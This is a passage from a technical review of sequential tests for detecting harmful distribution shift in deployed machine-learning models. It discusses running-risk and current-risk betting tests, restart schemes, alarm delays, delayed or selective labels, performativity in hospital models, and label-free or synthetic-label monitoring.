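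Part of the remaining difference arises because the martingale ranks the size of every error, so it can react to changes that do not affect miscoverage. The risk test must also allow for uncertainty in the source risk, even at zero tolerance. Prinster and colleagues used the betting version of the test instead of the conjugate-mixture one. Every alarm after these shifts was correct, but a faster alarm is no advantage when the user would tolerate the shift, and Prinster and colleagues did not run the risk test on their benign examples. The results therefore support using the martingale to detect any concept shift quickly, but they are little help to a user who is willing to accept five more errors per hundred.

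The 2026 revision corrected the theory behind the weighted martingales. Earlier versions claimed a false alarm guarantee for essentially any null hypothesis from which one could compute the right weights. The authors found a gap in the proof while reviewing it with Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. The revision gives a counterexample with three observations in which a gambler can expect to profit even though the null hypothesis is true. The corrected theorem adds the assumption of *bag sufficiency*, which means that a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Independent data satisfy this assumption, so the correction does not affect the covariate-shift experiments.

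The software also departs from the theorem by keeping its reference set fixed once reweighting begins, which makes the ranks dependent in the way Kuang and Xia describe. The theorem then applies directly only to the first reweighted point, unless the user draws fresh reference data each time or assumes the set is large enough to represent the source exactly.

The 2022 simulations drew every point independently, so they did not test the harder problem of dependence over time. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a conformal martingale on real weather, traffic and electricity data. They found that it raised an alarm in all 135 runs without injected faults, because successive forecast errors were related. The running-risk test also assumes independent target points, so its false alarm level may not hold for forecasts either.

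## Late alarms and missing labels

A model that has worked well for a long time can fail badly before its running risk passes the limit, because the running risk weights old and new losses equally.

Take the example worked by hand, with its alarm line of 0.193 and constant bet of λ = 0.243, and suppose the true source risk is 10%, so that harm begins at 15%. The model errs on 10% of its first 1,000 target points and on 30% of those that follow. After u shifted points the running risk is

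(100 + 0.3u) / (1,000 + u)

which exceeds 15% only when u reaches 334. Until then an alarm would count as false. The test raises its alarm after about 1,807 shifted points. If the error rate had been 30% from the start, it would have needed only 199.

With these settings, an alarm requires an average error rate above 22.3%. The error rate on shifted points is 7.7 percentage points above that level, and the rate on earlier points was 12.3 below it, so each earlier point adds about 1.6 shifted points to the delay. After 10,000 earlier points, the delay would be about 16,300. A tighter lower bound would shorten the delay only to a limited extent, because the running risk itself takes 869 shifted points to reach 0.193 and a valid lower bound is unlikely to get there sooner.

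Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, analyse a similar detector that has no tolerance. It runs one confidence sequence and raises an alarm when the latest interval no longer overlaps an earlier one. Its delay also grows with the length of the good period, but for long periods it grows only as the square root of that length. With a tolerance, the delay grows in proportion to the length, because the running risk has to rise by a fixed amount however narrow the interval has become.

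### Starting a new test at every point

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this delay by starting a new test at every time point. In the example, the test that starts at point 1,001 uses only shifted points, so it rejects after 199 of them, regardless of the earlier data.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker and limits only how often false alarms occur. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations. The argument runs roughly as follows. By time N, at most N tests have started, and each has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, so the chance of a false alarm by time N is at most Nδ. This implies an average of at least about half of 1/δ, and Lorden's proof removes the factor of one half.

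A user who switches to this scheme has to choose a much smaller δ, since 0.05 would guarantee an average of only 20 observations before a false alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas suggest 0.001 as a rough guide. With the example's bet and alarm line unchanged, the alarm comes after about 371 shifted points if δ_T = 0.001 and about 495 if δ_T = 0.0001, both far sooner than 1,807. These settings guarantee an average of at least 1,000 and 10,000 points before a false alarm, respectively, but only if U_S is not too low.

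Restarting also changes the null hypothesis. Because a test starts at every point, the average loss from any starting point onwards has to stay within the limit, which is possible only if the expected loss at every point does. An afternoon of expected losses above the limit therefore counts as a harmful shift, even if the running risk stays within the limit.

Shekhar and Ramdas build their main detector from two confidence sequences. One runs forward from the first observation, and the other, recomputed at every step, runs backward from the newest. The detector raises the alarm when the two no longer overlap. Its average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, where α is the error probability of each sequence, and the bound on its expected delay does not grow with the length of the period before the change. In one simulated run, the mean of unit-variance Gaussian data rose from 0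 to 0.4 after 800 observations, and the detector raised the alarm at observation 1,264.

They also use the detector to find harmful shifts by comparing an upper bound on the model's earlier risk with a lower bound on its recent risk. The baseline comes from the deployment, so the user needs no labelled source data. But if the model is bad from its first day, there is no change to detect, and P&R's comparison with the source would work better.

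Later the same year, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, replaced the pair of sequences with a scheme closer to Lorden's. The scheme starts a new confidence sequence at every step and raises the alarm when no value lies in all of them. It brings the guaranteed average time before a false alarm back up to 1/α and, unlike the running-risk test, allows dependent observations.

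### Testing the current risk

Timans and colleagues use a stricter null hypothesis, which concerns the risk at every step. Under this hypothesis, harm in the example begins at the first shifted point instead of the 334th.

The alarm can still come late, because their gambler bets that the model's losses will be high. He loses money while the model does well and must win it back after the shift. Suppose he bets against a limit of 0.193 and always uses λ = 0.69, the ideal bet for a 30% error rate. In the first 1,000 points his wealth shrinks by a factor of about e⁸⁴, and it then takes roughly 2,700 shifted points to reach 40. This is why the worst-case delay that Timans and colleagues derive grows with the length of the good period.

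In practice they let the gambler set each bet from the mean and variance of past losses. He bets nothing while that mean is below the limit, which protects most of his money. But if he used the mean of all past losses, he would bet nothing until that overall mean passed the limit, and the old delay would return. A sliding window avoids this by using only recent losses, for instance the last 50. Timans and colleagues warn that a window also raises the chance of a false alarm when the losses it retains are misleading. The guarantee still holds as long as the window only determines the bets, because each bet still depends only on the past. It would fail if the user also deleted old losses from the gambler's wealth.

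Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on satellite images of buildings and land use, with a classifier trained on the first 11 years of a 16-year collection and monitored on the rest. The risk was miscoverage, and its limit was 10%. Over 50 trials, their betting test had the shortest delays of the methods that controlled false alarms. Alarms based on the plain running average of the losses came too early for some settings of the classifier. Their test doesn't use that rule, because it compares the limit with a lower confidence bound instead of the average.

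Zhang and colleagues, who keep the running risk in their own method, reply that they want to detect persistent degradation, whereas tests of the current risk detect momentary violations. This distinction matters if an alarm means taking a model offline and retraining it at great expense, since a user may well prefer to ignore a failure that ends by itself. But the running risk is an odd measure of persistence, because how long the same failure must last to count as harmful depends on the age of the deployment. In the example, a jump to 30% has to last for 334 points after 1,000 good ones and for 33,334 points after 100,000 good ones. A user who cares about persistence would do better to decide how long a failure must last and choose a window or a restart schedule accordingly.

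### Labels that are late, selective or altered

These delays are counted in labelled points, and the number of patients or customers seen before an alarm can be much larger. If a clinic sees 50 patients a day and learns each true diagnosis after 90 days, the 199 patients in the example arrive over about four days, but the monitor receives each label 90 days later. In those 90 days, the model makes about 4,500 more predictions. If the clinic labels only a random 5% of its cases, it takes nearly 4,000 patients to collect 199 labels.

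Neither problem affects the false alarm guarantee, provided that the labels that have arrived are representative. When labels are delayed, the first ones often aren't representative. For example, a biopsy can confirm a tumour within days, but confirming that a patient had none takes a year of follow-up, so the first labels would come mostly from patients with cancer.

An unrepresentative sample can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a model rates 20% of patients as high-risk. It errs on 30% of them and on 5% of the rest, so its overall risk is 10%. If only the low-risk patients have usable labels, the monitor measures a risk of 5%. If the error rate among the high-risk patients then rose to 80%, the overall risk would double to 20%, but the monitor would still measure 5%.

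*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) examines how a hospital model's predictions can change the outcomes they were meant to predict, an effect called *performativity*. Its example is TREWS, a system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care. When the estimate is high, doctors are more likely to prescribe antibiotics. If the drugs prevent shock, a correct warning is recorded as a mistake. The hospital can leave treated patients out of the monitoring, but the remaining patients are mostly those with low risk estimates. Feng and colleagues found that monitoring the misclassification rate without adjusting for who gets treated can significantly delay detection.

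The textbook correction gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. To calculate these weights, the hospital needs each patient's probability of treatment, which shifts as doctors gain or lose trust in the model. A more serious problem is that a good, trusted model leaves almost no high-risk patients untreated. In the simulation with the highest trust, a monitor using these weights detected nothing, even though Feng and colleagues gave it the true treatment probabilities.

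They propose monitoring calibration instead, by comparing predicted with observed frequencies among patients who have the same predicted risk. If doctors decide on treatment from the predicted risk alone, the untreated patients at a given risk level are typical of everyone at that level, so the selection does not bias the comparison. The method can also adjust for other recorded factors that influence doctors, and it still works when there are unrecorded ones, as long as the bias they cause stays constant. Applied to a model of nausea after surgery, it raised an alarm in late 2020, after the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed which patients had operations. This is probably the right approach where predictions drive treatment, but it does not answer Podkopaev and Ramdas's question, because a calibration curve can shift while the average loss stays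 within the tolerance.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

Where labels are scarce, later researchers have tried to estimate the losses. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, the *error estimator*, to predict from an input how large the deployed model's error will be. The simplest use of these estimates would be to replace the real errors in the running-risk test, but such estimators are poor. In the paper's experiments with synthetic shifts, they explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the errors.

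Ranking errors is easier than predicting their size, and the method relies on this. From labelled source data, Amoukou and colleagues choose one threshold that defines a high error and another above which the estimator flags a point. They choose the pair that catches the most high errors while keeping the proportion of mistaken flags below a limit such as 20%. After deployment, they count flags and use the inequality

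share of high errors ≥ share of points flagged − share of points flagged by mistake

Without labels they cannot observe the last term, so they use its value on the source data instead. They then combine a confidence sequence for the share of flagged points with a margin for the source estimate to get a lower bound, as in the original test. The false alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that mistaken flags are, on average, no more common in the target than in the source.

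They tested this on US census data, where a model trained on one state's 2014 records predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Other states and years provided natural shifts, and the tolerance was zero. The flag-counting method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The version that plugged in estimated errors detected 1%, and 19% of its alarms were false. These results are for a more sensitive variant that looks for a rise in flagged points that also have high errors. Such points can become more common even if high errors overall do not, because the estimator may get better at finding them.

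The key assumption held in only about half the cases, both here and in the experiments with synthetic shifts. Amoukou and colleagues note that the violations were small, often below 0.01. A user could offset a violation by raising the tolerance by the same amount, but would need labels to measure it. A more serious limitation is that the flags depend only on the inputs. If a disease begins to produce different symptoms in patients whose scans look the same as before, the number of flags stays the same and the alarm doesn't go off.

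In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to models that adjust their own parameters during use by learning from the unlabelled inputs they receive. Instead of an error estimator, they use the deployed model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to its most likely label. Because adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, they reset the uncertainty threshold after every update, using 1,000 labelled source points. Their assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues because it allows mistaken flags to become more common in the target, provided that the high losses that escape flagging make up for the increase.

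On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches of images under the most severe Gaussian noise, for all the adaptation methods in the main comparison and with the false alarm level set at 0.2. It raised no alarm on uncorrupted images. It also detected a model that had adapted so aggressively that it gave every image the same label, which is harder than it may appear because the monitor relies on that model's own confidence. The model's uncertainty did not work as a signal for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, so Schirmer and colleagues replaced it with a measure of distance to the nearest class.

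Under the most severe noise, the assumption failed throughout the stream for the model that did not adapt. The threshold never moved, because the method resets it only when the model changes. A hospital with an ordinary fixed model therefore can't rely on this version's guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues also concede that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, and they suggest a limit on the average time to a false alarm for such cases.

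A few true labels remove the need for this kind of assumption. Zhang and colleagues have another model, such as a large language model, produce synthetic labels for the unlabelled points, and use the true labels to measure how far the synthetic ones are off. In its simplest form, their estimate at each step is

average loss on unlabelled points, using synthetic labels
+ average loss on labelled points, using true labels
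− average loss on labelled points, using synthetic labels

Suppose that, using synthetic labels, the error rate is 12% on the unlabelled points and 13% on the labelled ones, while the true labels give 20% on the labelled ones. The estimate is then 12 + 20 − 13 = 19%. Errors in the synthetic labels shift the first and last terms equally on average, so the shifts cancel and the estimate is unbiased however bad the labels are. Good synthetic labels reduce the estimate's variance, which tightens the lower bound. The method uses past data to set a weight on the two synthetic terms, which limits how much uninformative labels can increase the variance.

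In their language-model experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice questions that became harder at step 200. Each step included one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The new method, which also used synthetic labels, raised its alarm near step 500, and the original test, which used only the labelled questions, near step 530. The synthetic labels therefore shortened the delay after the crossing from about 250 steps to about 220. The average alarm step ranged from 509 with the weakest labelling model to 450 with the strongest. In a similar experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the new method raised its alarm at about step 760 and the original test at about step 800, while the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised none.

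Those delays are for δ = 0.25, which permits a false alarm in one deployment out of four, and a stricter level would lengthen them. Selective labels are also a problem for the method. Its guarantee holds whatever the quality of the synthetic labels, but only if the labelled and unlabelled points at each step come from the same distribution. If a hospital has true labels only for its untreated patients, the correction will be right for those patients but may be wrong for the rest.
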